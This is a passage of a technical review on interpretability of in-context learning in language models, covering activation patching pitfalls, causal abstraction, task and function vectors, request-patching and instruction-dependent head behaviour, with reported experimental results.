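Suppose we now patch from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference in the first number, which the network ignores, to change the second,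 which the network normally leaves at 0. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network stores x along this direction.

One check is to remove the ignored part of the direction and patch again. In the toy network, this would leave only the second number, which is zero in both runs, so the effect would disappear. Zhengxuan Wu and coauthors replied in 2024 that such effects need not be illusions, since a direction can be meaningful even if part of it has no effect on later layers. This is a fair point about directions in general, but the toy network's patch works through a route that ordinary inputs never activate.

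### Causal abstraction

Geiger and others developed a general theory of these tests, which they set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). An algorithm describes a network at a higher level if the two respond to interventions in the same way. This requires an alignment, which matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's state. For every pair of inputs, it must then be true that

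network's output after swapping the matched state = algorithm's output after swapping the variable

Suppose an account says that a model infers the task and then applies it to the query. Under this algorithm, if the task from a prompt asking for Kenya's continent replaces the task in a prompt asking for Japan's capital, the answer becomes "Asia". For the account to hold on this pair, the network must also answer "Asia" when the experimenter copies the internal state that is thought to represent the task from the first prompt to the second. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the algorithm and the network give the same answer after the swap.

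The network state that matches a variable in the algorithm may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. The method trains the rotation so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's.

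*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learned mapping can be any reversible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions one can match any algorithm to any network that performs the task. The two main assumptions are that each layer's state still identifies the input, and that for each output, every layer has some state that can produce it. A flexible enough mapping can therefore compute the algorithm's answer from the states and choose a state that produces this answer, in which case the mapping does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

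Their experiments showed that training can find such mappings. In one task, a model had to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. The mappings reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The experimenters scored the mappings on held-out examples, so this was not just memorisation. But for another algorithm on a small network, accuracy stayed around 50%, probably because the mapping was not flexible enough.

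Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control. If the search also succeeds there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. This made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1b continued with a singular or plural verb, a rule no competent English model would follow. The mapping linked a direction that separates the genders to an unrelated direction that changes the verb.

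The same method appeared to find a more plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Copying its value from "18 and 11", which has no carry, into "27 and 64" changed the answer from 91 to 81. But removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. About 45% of sums with random digits need a carry, so removing a signal the model relied on should have lowered accuracy much more. Backup components could have made up for some of the loss.

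Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing any learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. When Qwen2.5-0.5B read one film review, patching the learned direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 had 8.5 times the effect of patching the whole state. This is possible because the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction. Most such excesses shrank when the researchers trained the direction to match a target effect rather than to maximise the effect. But the comparison would miss the misleading direction in the three-number network, because patching the whole state there also gives 5.

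These results favour studying tasks by swapping whole states or the outputs of whole heads where possible. Such swaps depend little on a learned mapping, but they may move other information along with the task.

### A test with predictions fixed in advance

Even a sound method can mislead if the experimenter tries many layers, prompts and tasks and reports only the one that worked. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) tried to prevent this by fixing the candidates, controls and criteria before seeing the confirmation data. Shan tested whether the difference between two operations in one set of symbols would also work in another.

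For example, Shan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the number 3, asking once for the next number and once for the previous one, and subtracted the model's internal state for "next" from its state for "previous". Adding this difference while the model is finding the letter after "i" should move its answer from "j" towards "h".

Of 36 candidate combinations of wording, symbols and operations, five passed in the first set of data and three in the second, but only one passed in both. The results are slightly better than these counts suggest, because a candidate counted only if the model did the underlying tasks well enough. Only 12 candidates qualified in the first set and six in the second. Of the five that passed in the first set, two did not qualify in the second and two missed the statistical threshold.

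The successful candidate had a recovery of 0.55. Random vectors of the same length averaged about 0.03, so the size of the change does not explain the effect. But the difference between a wrong pair of operations, scaled to the same length, gave about 0.29, so roughly half of the effect was not specific to the intended operation. Recovery was measured by the margin between the new answer and the old one, "j", so the wrong difference may have raised it mainly by making "j" less likely.

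The record of the predictions was private, so outsiders can't easily check what Shan fixed in advance. A rerun with different software reproduced the estimates exactly, which checked the code. But the rerun used the same model and layers and no independently sampled data, so it did not show that the result holds more widely.

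## Extracting, transplanting and mixing task representations

In October 2023, two research groups independently reported that they could copy a task from one prompt into another by moving a single vector. One group took the vector from the residual stream at the last position, and the other built it from the outputs of a few attention heads at the same position.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles demonstrations in two stages. The earlier layers compress the demonstrations into a vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query x:

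answer = f(x; θ(demonstrations))

Take the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the model should answer "Yellow". In an ordinary run, the state at the last arrow may already depend on "Corn", and the later layers can still look back at the demonstrations. To separate the two stages, Hendel and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Replace "Corn" with a dummy query such as "Plum", so that the state can't contain anything about corn.
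2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, with no demonstrations.
4. During that run, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow after layer L with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

They chose L by trying different layers on separate examples, and middle layers worked best. They tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or a country's capital. The models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. Without the vector, they reached 10% to 20%.

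In another test, the researchers gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for a different one.

| Task in the demonstrations | Accuracy on it without the vector | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on that task with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 92% | Upper case | 77% |
| Last item of a list | 95% | First item of a list | 78% |
| Past tense | 96% | "-ing" form | 95% |

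So the vector mostly overrode the demonstrations, even though the later layers could still attend to them. The demonstrations may have had some influence in the first two pairs, where accuracy on the inserted task was lower.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to a small number of attention heads. They first ran the model on many prompts for each task and recorded every head's average output at the last position. Next, they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that "hot" might go with "night", which makes the task hard to infer. They then replaced one head's output in the shuffled run with that head's average output for the task, and measured how much this helped:

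effect of a head = P(correct answer | head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | no replacement)

Averaging this over all the shuffled prompts and tasks gives the head's average causal effect. A task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. To apply the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers.

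The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations.

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | With the vector | No demonstrations | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

With the vector added, accuracy was higher when the prompt contained shuffled demonstrations, which still showed the right format and kinds of answer, than when it contained none. However, the gain from adding the vector was not larger with shuffled demonstrations. In Llama 2 70B, the vector raised accuracy by 44 percentage points with shuffled demonstrations and 76 with none. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding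 the antonym vector raised the share of continuations that contained the antonym from under 3% to between 46% and 68%, depending on the sentence.

Decoding the function vector for capitals with the logit lens gives words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors work only by making such words likely. They constructed new vectors that matched only the 100 most probable words of each original. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so that function vector must contain more than a list of likely answers. Accuracy on capitals fell less, from 83.2% to 58.1%. Making capital cities more likely in general may be enough for much of that task, because the query already makes the right one more likely than the others.

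These methods do less well on a wider range of tasks. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared them on Llama-3.1-8B using 57 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. Accuracy was 76.8% with ten demonstrations, 59.1% with task vectors, 33.2% with function vectors and 9.9% with neither demonstrations nor vectors. The paper's own method, which learns how strongly to overwrite each attention head for a given task, reached 90.0%.

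Park and colleagues also found that similar tasks share important heads, while dissimilar tasks do not. This may partly explain the low score for function vectors, which draw on the same fixed set of heads for every task. The method used labelled examples to find the settings that worked best, so the 90.0% does not measure how much of the task the heads carry in an ordinary run.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

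Todd and colleagues also tested whether they could make the vector for a new task out of vectors for other tasks. Their inputs were lists, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and the new task was to give the capital of the last country. They combined three vectors:

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

The subtraction should remove "first" and leave "capital", which then combines with "last". The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on seven of the eight tasks tested.

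| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Function vector extracted for this task | Combination of three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Company that makes a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

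Combining function vectors by arithmetic worked for capitals, where it beat even the demonstrations, but mostly failed for antonyms and French. It also did poorly on past tenses and plurals, but the vectors extracted directly for those tasks did no better, so the problem there seems to be using a function vector without demonstrations rather than the combination. French is the only task in the table where the combined vector did clearly worse than the directly extracted one.

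Todd and colleagues suggest that combining task representations arithmetically can work because a model uses separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it. If so, the method may not extend to tasks that compete to transform the same word.

### Mixing two competing tasks

Xiong and colleagues used task vectors to study what happens inside Llama-3 8B when a prompt mixes demonstrations of several tasks. In one set, the tasks were to copy the first of two numbers, copy the second, or add them. In the other, the tasks were to translate a two-digit number into French, German or Italian.

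Xiong and colleagues extracted vectors from single-task and mixed prompts, then projected them onto two axes chosen with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups. The vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for those tasks, and the vectors from prompts with equal shares of all three tasks lay near the middle. This resembles what Yan and colleagues found in small transformers, whose states were averages of task vectors weighted by each task's posterior probability. But the vectors have thousands of dimensions, so a mixed prompt's vector could differ from the average in many directions that the two axes don't show.

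They then tested whether an average is enough to produce both answers. For the two copying tasks, they calculated

V = λ × V(copy first) + (1 − λ) × V(copy second)

and patched V into the model on new queries of the form "25@37=". They varied λ between 0 and 1, with 100 queries for each value, and did the same with German and Italian translation. Intermediate averages gave substantial probability to both tasks' answers. In the translation test, irrelevant outputs received a large share of the probability in total, but the two right answers were still usually the two most probable outputs.

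This is good evidence that a single blended state can be enough for task superposition. V came from other prompts, so it could not have contained the answers to the new query. The layers after the patch must have computed both answers. However, both tests paired very similar tasks. Blending copying with adding would have been a harder test, because the later layers would have needed to do two different kinds of computation.

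The averages did not fully reproduce the effect of mixed prompts. They led to more irrelevant output, and the probabilities of the two answers varied less linearly with λ than with the shares of demonstrations in a real prompt.

Some of the irrelevant output may come from the transplant rather than the mixing, since even single task vectors lost some accuracy in Hendel and colleagues' experiments. The less linear response is also unsurprising, because a linear change in the internal state can produce an S-shaped curve in the probabilities. Suppose that moving λ from 0 to 1 shifts the first answer's lead over the second steadily from −5 to 5 logits. At λ = 0.7 the lead is 2 logits, which gives the first answer a probability of 0.88 rather than 0.7.

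If real mixed prompts produce a nearly straight line, the model must be doing something that simple averaging leaves out. The state might not move in proportion to the shares of demonstrations, or later layers might attend to the demonstrations again and adjust the balance. Patching in the vector from a real mixed prompt could help distinguish these possibilities. If this produced the same probabilities as the full prompt, the vector would already contain the right balance. If it behaved like the average, later layers or other positions would account for the difference.

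### How the demonstrations add up

A blended state could arise quite naturally from the way attention works. A different group, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, point out that the output u of any attention head can be written exactly as

u = w × u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it gave the demonstrations no attention, w is the share of its attention that goes to other tokens, and b is what it copies from the demonstrations. If a head gives the demonstrations 70% of its attention, w is 0.3. The term b is a sum with one part for each demonstration, weighted by attention.

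So a function vector always has one part per demonstration. But each part could depend on the other demonstrations in the prompt, and the weights could change completely from prompt to prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested whether they do, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. They blocked attention so that the last position could see only one demonstration and the query, and extracted a function vector for that demonstration. Then they tried to reconstruct the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum:

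v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depended only on a demonstration's position in the prompt and were the same for a whole batch of prompts. Even so, the weighted sums explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. Inserting a reconstructed vector into a prompt with no demonstrations had most of the effect of inserting the original.

Fixed weights are not a full explanation when some demonstrations are more informative than others. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote prompts in which two-thirds of the demonstrations fit more than one task and the rest fit only one. The function vector heads gave more attention to the unambiguous demonstrations, even when the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information. Each demonstration's keys help determine how much attention it receives. When the researchers replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys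 from unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared.

When the demonstrations could exchange information as usual, attention became more concentrated. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy:

H = −(sum over demonstrations of p × log p) / log n

where p is a demonstration's share of the attention and n is the number of demonstrations. An even spread gives 1. Letting the demonstrations exchange information reduced H by 0.08 to 0.15 on average in ambiguous prompts. For comparison, moving from an even spread over three demonstrations to shares of 60%, 20% and 20% reduces it by about 0.13. In ordinary prompts, the exchange hardly changed H, and with ten demonstrations it shifted some attention from later ones to earlier ones.

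This exchange could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing the content they copy. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by taking the queries and keys from one run and the values from another. Changing attention helped more consistently, particularly in ambiguous prompts, while the effect of changing the content varied.

Xiong et al.'s earlier hand-built network counts ambiguous demonstrations in full, although under Bayes' rule only decisive ones change the odds between competing tasks. Gemma gives more weight to the decisive demonstrations, which brings it closer to Bayes' rule than simple counting would. The study did not compare Gemma's attention with a posterior, so we don't know whether it gives them the right amount of weight.

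### Tasks that a single vector does not carry

The early experiments used simple tasks with short answers, and Hendel and colleagues warned that harder tasks might need more than one vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found that a single vector can also fail on fairly simple tasks. They propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, a weighted combination of the real ones.

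Their argument uses a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Such a network can predict by building a matrix W from the demonstrations and multiplying the query by it. One demonstration gives a matrix of rank one, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. Now suppose the task works in both directions, so that x must become y and y must become x:

Wx = y and Wy = x

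Both x and y must then be multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice gives back x, so c² = 1. A rank-one matrix can therefore do the task only if y is x or −x.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Task vectors gave 91% accuracy at changing letters to upper case and 99% at changing them to lower case. Accuracy fell to 55% when the model had to switch the case of either kind of letter, although it scored 100% with the demonstrations in the prompt. With the task vector, it often gave the right letter in the wrong case. Antonyms also work in both directions, but there the task vector came closer to the demonstrations, with 73% accuracy compared with 83%. Dong and colleagues explain this exception by treating an antonym as roughly the negative of a word's vector.

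The 55% result does not rule out a single vector that carries this task. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so a vector that meant "switch the case" could in principle be enough. The extraction method may also have lowered the score. If the query in the source prompt is "d", the state at the last arrow may encode "upper case", because that is what "d" needs, and such a vector would get about half of the new queries right.

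Inserting more task vectors improved accuracy only slightly. With four demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-13B was 67.2% accurate on two-way tasks. Inserting a task vector at the last arrow raised this to 70.4%, and inserting one at every arrow raised it to 72.5%.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested such vectors on two negation tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. One task was to find the negating word in a sentence, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other was to identify the part of the sentence that the word affects. Among queries that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations, the vectors restored about 80% to 90% of answers on the first task but between 0% and 50% on the second, depending on the model and answer format.

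Identifying the affected part usually takes several words, but this can't fully explain why the vectors had little effect. In GPT-J, they still had little effect in a format that required only the last affected word. However, both models did poorly in that format even with demonstrations, so some of the answers counted as right may have been correct by chance.

In both cases the right output depends closely on the input, while the inserted vector is the same for every input. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues address this with their formula for a head's output. They save the average w and b for each head and apply them to the head's output on the new query instead of adding a fixed vector, so the effect varies with the input. Across four models and eight tasks, including mathematical reasoning, this gave the best overall results of the training-free methods they compared. The formula is exact only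 with the w and b of a particular prompt, so using averages is an approximation.

### Vectors for parts of a task

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors in Llama-3-8B on a far larger collection of 3,096 tasks, such as rewriting sentences and classifying topics. Another language model scored the answers out of 10. The vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32, but even there the average correctness score was below 3. They did well on some tasks, such as classifying "World Cup football results" as sport, but gave almost no benefit on others. For example, when asked to label the parts of speech in a sentence, the model attempted the labels with demonstrations but just repeated the sentence with the vector.

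To find out why, Tikhonov and colleagues studied a task with clear parts, in which a language model read a description of a car and wrote its colour, city and model in a fixed format. They compared an ordinary task vector, inserted once before the answer, with separate vectors taken from the matching points in a demonstration's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 cars.

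| Token to predict | No vector | One task vector | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The words "color", "city" and "model" are the same in every answer, so a vector could have carried them over from the demonstration. The cars' details are better evidence because they vary. A vector from a demonstration about a green car made the model write "red" for a red car, so the vector must have carried the instruction to give the colour rather than the colour itself.

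Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied where in a prompt a model forms states that can transfer a task to another prompt. They gave Gemma 3 models prompts with each query after "Q:" and each answer after "A:". On most tasks, the state at the colon just before the answer could transfer the task to a prompt with no demonstrations. States at the other formatting tokens had almost no effect, even though a linear probe could identify the task from nearly all of them. The model therefore has information about the task through most of the prompt, but puts it in a transferable form only when it is about to answer.

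The vectors from the colon improved with more demonstrations on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were counting the fruits and counting the colours in a list of three words. With 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy on these two tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single state may not be able to trigger.

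Li and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for a different task on each of several words. The vector from the colon restored only the first task, and states that could transfer the later tasks appeared at the commas before those tasks' answers. By contrast, in the earlier mixed prompts from Xiong and colleagues, one vector supported two tasks because either might apply to the next answer. When the order is fixed, the model seems to prepare each task shortly before it is needed. But inserting states at the commas alone did not fully restore the later tasks, so Li and colleagues think the information is spread over the colon and the commas.

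## Changing the task inside a model while the prompt stays the same

Most of these task vectors supplied the task for a new prompt that had no useful demonstrations. Two studies instead start from a prompt that already states its task clearly, and change the task inside the model without changing the prompt.

### Swapping one question for another

Variengien and Winsor built ORION, a collection of 15 datasets in which every prompt has a context C and a request R. Often the context is a short story and the request is a question about it. R(C) stands for the right answer.

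*A Universal Emergent Decomposition of Retrieval Tasks in Language Models* (Variengien, 2023) gives an example with two prompts. Prompt 1 has a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, so the correct answer is "London". Prompt 2 has a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character, so the correct answer is "Bob". The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last position from a run on prompt 1 into a run on prompt 2, and the model's answer to prompt 2 then depends on which layer is copied.

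| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Bob, or R2(C2) | Nothing that affects the answer |
| Middle | Paris, or R1(C2) | The question from prompt 1, but not its story |
| Late | London, or R1(C1) | The finished answer to prompt 1 |

"Paris" is informative because neither prompt would normally produce it. The model has applied the question from prompt 1 to the story from prompt 2, which Variengien and Winsor call request-patching. This works because the patch changes only the last position, so the later layers can still use the information about Bob and Paris at earlier positions.

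In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the swap worked best at layers 15 and 16, where the model gave the swapped answer as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. (The paper's written definitions of the boundary layers have two of the answers the wrong way round, but its figure shows the order in the table.)

The success rate jumped from zero to its maximum between layers 14 and 15. Even so, the model may process the question over several layers at the positions of the question's words, after which attention heads copy the result to the last position. Variengien therefore describes the best layer for the swap as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer, not as the place where either happens.

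### How widely the swap works

The researchers tested 18 models from four families, with 125 million to 70 billion weights. They kept the 106 combinations of model and dataset in which the model was more than 70% accurate without intervention. In 98 of these, the swapped answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. In 56, it reached more than 90%. These figures come from the best layer for each combination, which inflates them slightly, but choosing among a few dozen layers is very unlikely to produce such high probabilities by chance.

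The datasets cover six kinds of problem, including translation, Python code and recalling facts. In the factual datasets, the context is only a person or a country. Copying the state from "What is the capital of France?" into a question about Malaysia's language should make the model name Malaysia's capital. The swap also worked in a dataset where the question comes before the story in some prompts and after it in others.

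Variengien and Winsor also tested an algorithm that first works out the request and then applies it to the context. Its interchange intervention accuracy, adjusted for each model's normal performance, was above 85% in 91 of the 106 combinations. This score is weaker evidence than it sounds because it averages one early, one middle and one late swap. The researchers chose the early and late layers because swaps there gave the expected answers. If those two swaps always succeed, the middle one needs to succeed only 55% of the time for the average to reach 85%.

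The clear exception was a dataset of random strings. Each prompt repeats pairs such as "etmNX:TzgIS" in varying order and ends with the first half of one pair, which the model has to complete. The swap worked in smaller models, usually at earlier layers than for other tasks, but mostly failed in large ones. Variengien and Winsor suggest, without having tested it, that large models have enough attention heads to repeat this simple task in overlapping layers, so that no single layer holds the request without part of the answer.

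In this kind of task, the request can also include the item to look up as well as the kind of job. Variengien describes copying the state from a prompt ending "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" into one ending "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:". The model then answers "3", which follows "B" in the second prompt. If the state meant "continue the repeated pattern", the model should answer "E".

### Which heads retrieve the answer

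The same layers retrieve the answer on different prompts, but the components involved within those layers vary widely. Variengien and Winsor used path patching in Pythia-2.8b to find the heads and feed-forward blocks that directly raised the right answer's logit, and listed each one responsible for more than 3% of the total effect. The lists for different prompts overlapped by only 18% on average. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt gave an overlap of 83%, so noise explains little of the variation.

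Part of the difference between prompts comes from the question, but prompts that all asked for the city still overlapped by only 23%. One head in layer 20 helped retrieve the city when it was Valencia but contributed little for other cities. Another head did the same for Cusco.

Later work on other models also found that the heads involved change with the context. According to *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), 12 heads in Llama-2-7B always attend to the required information, while other retrieval heads become active only in some contexts. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues tracked such heads from one generated token to the next. They counted a head as retrieving if it attended most to a token in the relevant passage and the model then produced that token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were retrieving at each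 step, but 238 retrieved at least once.

Lin and colleagues found that disabling the heads that were retrieving at a given step did far more damage than disabling a similar number of the heads that retrieve most often overall. The comparison favours the first group because they chose it after seeing which heads were attending to the right token. Still, it shows that the heads that retrieve most often can't just replace the ones retrieving at that step.

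Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found a more stable set of heads for choosing an item from a list. In one prompt, Llama-70B had to find the fruit in a list, and in another, the vehicle in a different list. Copying the queries of 79 heads (the vectors that determine where each head attends) from the first prompt into the second made the model rank the second list's fruit above its other items 86% of the time. The success rate was still 80% when the first list contained no fruit, so the queries did not simply carry an answer.

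The same heads worked for finding a person by profession (84%) but not for finding a rhyming word (4%). They also nearly stopped working when the question came before the list. In that case the model can mark each matching item as it reads the list. When Sen Sharma and colleagues added such a mark to an item that matched neither the written question nor the copied one, the model chose that item.

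Swapping the request at the last position can fail because the model has already used the request elsewhere. It's not clear why the swap still worked in ORION when the question came first. Variengien and Winsor used stories rather than lists, tested different models, and copied the whole residual stream instead of selected queries.

### The same facts under two instructions

ORION swaps combine a request from one prompt with a context from another. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the facts the same and varied the instruction, so any change in the model's processing must come from the instruction.

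Each prompt specifies whether the links A to B, B to C, and A to C are present. Under one instruction, the model must judge whether the path from A through B to C is complete. Under another, it must judge whether there is a direct link from A to C. If the path is complete but the direct link is missing, the right answer is "True" under the first instruction and "False" under the second. In a simpler pair of instructions, one is to judge whether the link in Fact 1 is present, and the other is to judge whether the link in Fact 2 is present.

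They used the simpler pair to change the task inside Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, which have 42 and 40 layers. Their task vector was the average difference between the states under the two questions. Adding it before layer 12 made both models answer about Fact 2 while the prompt still asked about Fact 1. Subtracting it had the reverse effect.

The edit changed the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers and on none of the 512 where they required the same one, so it did not just turn "True" into "False". Random edits of the same size changed no answers. Before the edit, the answer to the written question led the other answer by 9.0 logits in Gemma and 24.1 in Qwen. After the edit, it trailed by the same amounts.

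However, the edit covered every position from the number in the question to the end of the prompt. That number is the only word that differs between the two questions, so the edit is close to changing "1" to "2" in the model's internal copy of the prompt. Request-patching gives better evidence of where the model holds the task, because it changes only the last position. Reading a different fact is also a small change of task, and Mohapatra and Bassett did not try to switch a model from reading one link to checking a path.

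### What the same heads respond to

Mohapatra and Bassett then measured how the edit affected particular attention heads. For each head, they averaged the squared distance between its output when a fact was present and its output when the fact was absent. The table gives this average before and after the edit. The written question was always about Fact 1.

| Head | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
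| Gemma, layer 26 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 |
| Qwen, layer 32 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 |

Each head largely stopped responding to Fact 1 and responded to Fact 2 about as strongly as it had to Fact 1. Most heads in the later layers shifted the same way. On a scale where 1 is a complete shift to the other fact, the median head in the last third of the layers after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

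These heads may carry the answer, while earlier heads select the fact that determines it and switch facts when the task changes. This is a simpler explanation than each head having learned to read different facts for different tasks. The heads were chosen because their outputs differed clearly between prompts with the answer "True" and prompts with the answer "False". A head that carries the answer will respond to whichever fact determines it, even if the head's own job never changes.

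Resetting single heads also suggests that these heads did not play a large part in the switch. With the edit in place, resetting one head moved the answer back by only 0.2 to 0.7 logits more than random changes did, which is at most 1.6% of the total shift. Other heads probably carry much of the same information, so resetting a single head makes little difference.

### Influence and importance

A head can affect later components without mattering much to the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett measured the two separately, at three heads and one later point in the residual stream. To measure the influence of component i on a later component j, they pushed i's output up and then down along a fixed direction, and recorded how far j moved:

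influence of i on j = (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻) / 2δ

Here z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the positions of j after the two pushes, and δ is the size of each push. They measured both in standard deviations and set δ to 2. Importance is the fall in the right answer's margin m when they replace a component's output with its average:

importance of i = m − m_i

where m_i is the margin after the replacement.

The pattern of influence changed with the instruction in all five models tested. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third head rose from 0.011 under the path question to 0.024 under the direct-link question, while its influence on the later point in the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. These effects are small, since even at 0.045, a push of one standard deviation moved the later state by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation.

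To compare the two measures, Mohapatra and Bassett treated the influence values for a task as one vector and the importance values as another. They then calculated how far each vector rotated when the task changed. Influence rotated more than importance in all four models where they made this comparison. The difference was 30 degrees in Gemma, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 in Qwen and 0.8 in Falcon-H1-7B.

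The later point in the residual stream largely explains this result. It accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vectors, so those vectors hardly rotate when the heads' importance changes. In Gemma, that point's importance fell from 8.0 to 3.3 logits between the tasks, but the importance vector rotated by only 4 degrees. Among the three heads alone, influence rotated more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The evidence supports the claim that influence changes with the task, but not that it changes more than importance does.

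If the edit from Fact 1 to Fact 2 creates a natural task state, the pattern of influence should match the one that appears when the prompt's question is actually about Fact 2. The edit reduced the squared distance from that pattern by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen.

### Predicting one head from another

A further test used the earlier of the two heads in the table to predict the later one. Mohapatra and Bassett changed the earlier head's output along two directions and recorded the changes in the later head. If a₁ and a₂ are the changes they made and b₁ and b₂ are the changes that followed, the response map is

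M = ½ × (b₁a₁ᵀ / ‖a₁‖² + b₂a₂ᵀ / ‖a₂‖²)

Multiplying M by any change in the earlier head's output gives a predicted change in the later head. The researchers made two maps for each prompt, one with the edit and one without. They then replaced the earlier head's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different, and compared each map's prediction with what the later head did. The table gives the mean squared errors.

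| Prediction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the later head | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current task | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the map for the current task instead of the average reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. Compared with predicting no change, the map for the current task removed about 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. Because the map predicted poorly in Qwen, a difference between tasks would be hard to detect there, so the smaller reduction doesn't show that the connection between these heads depends much less on the task in Qwen.

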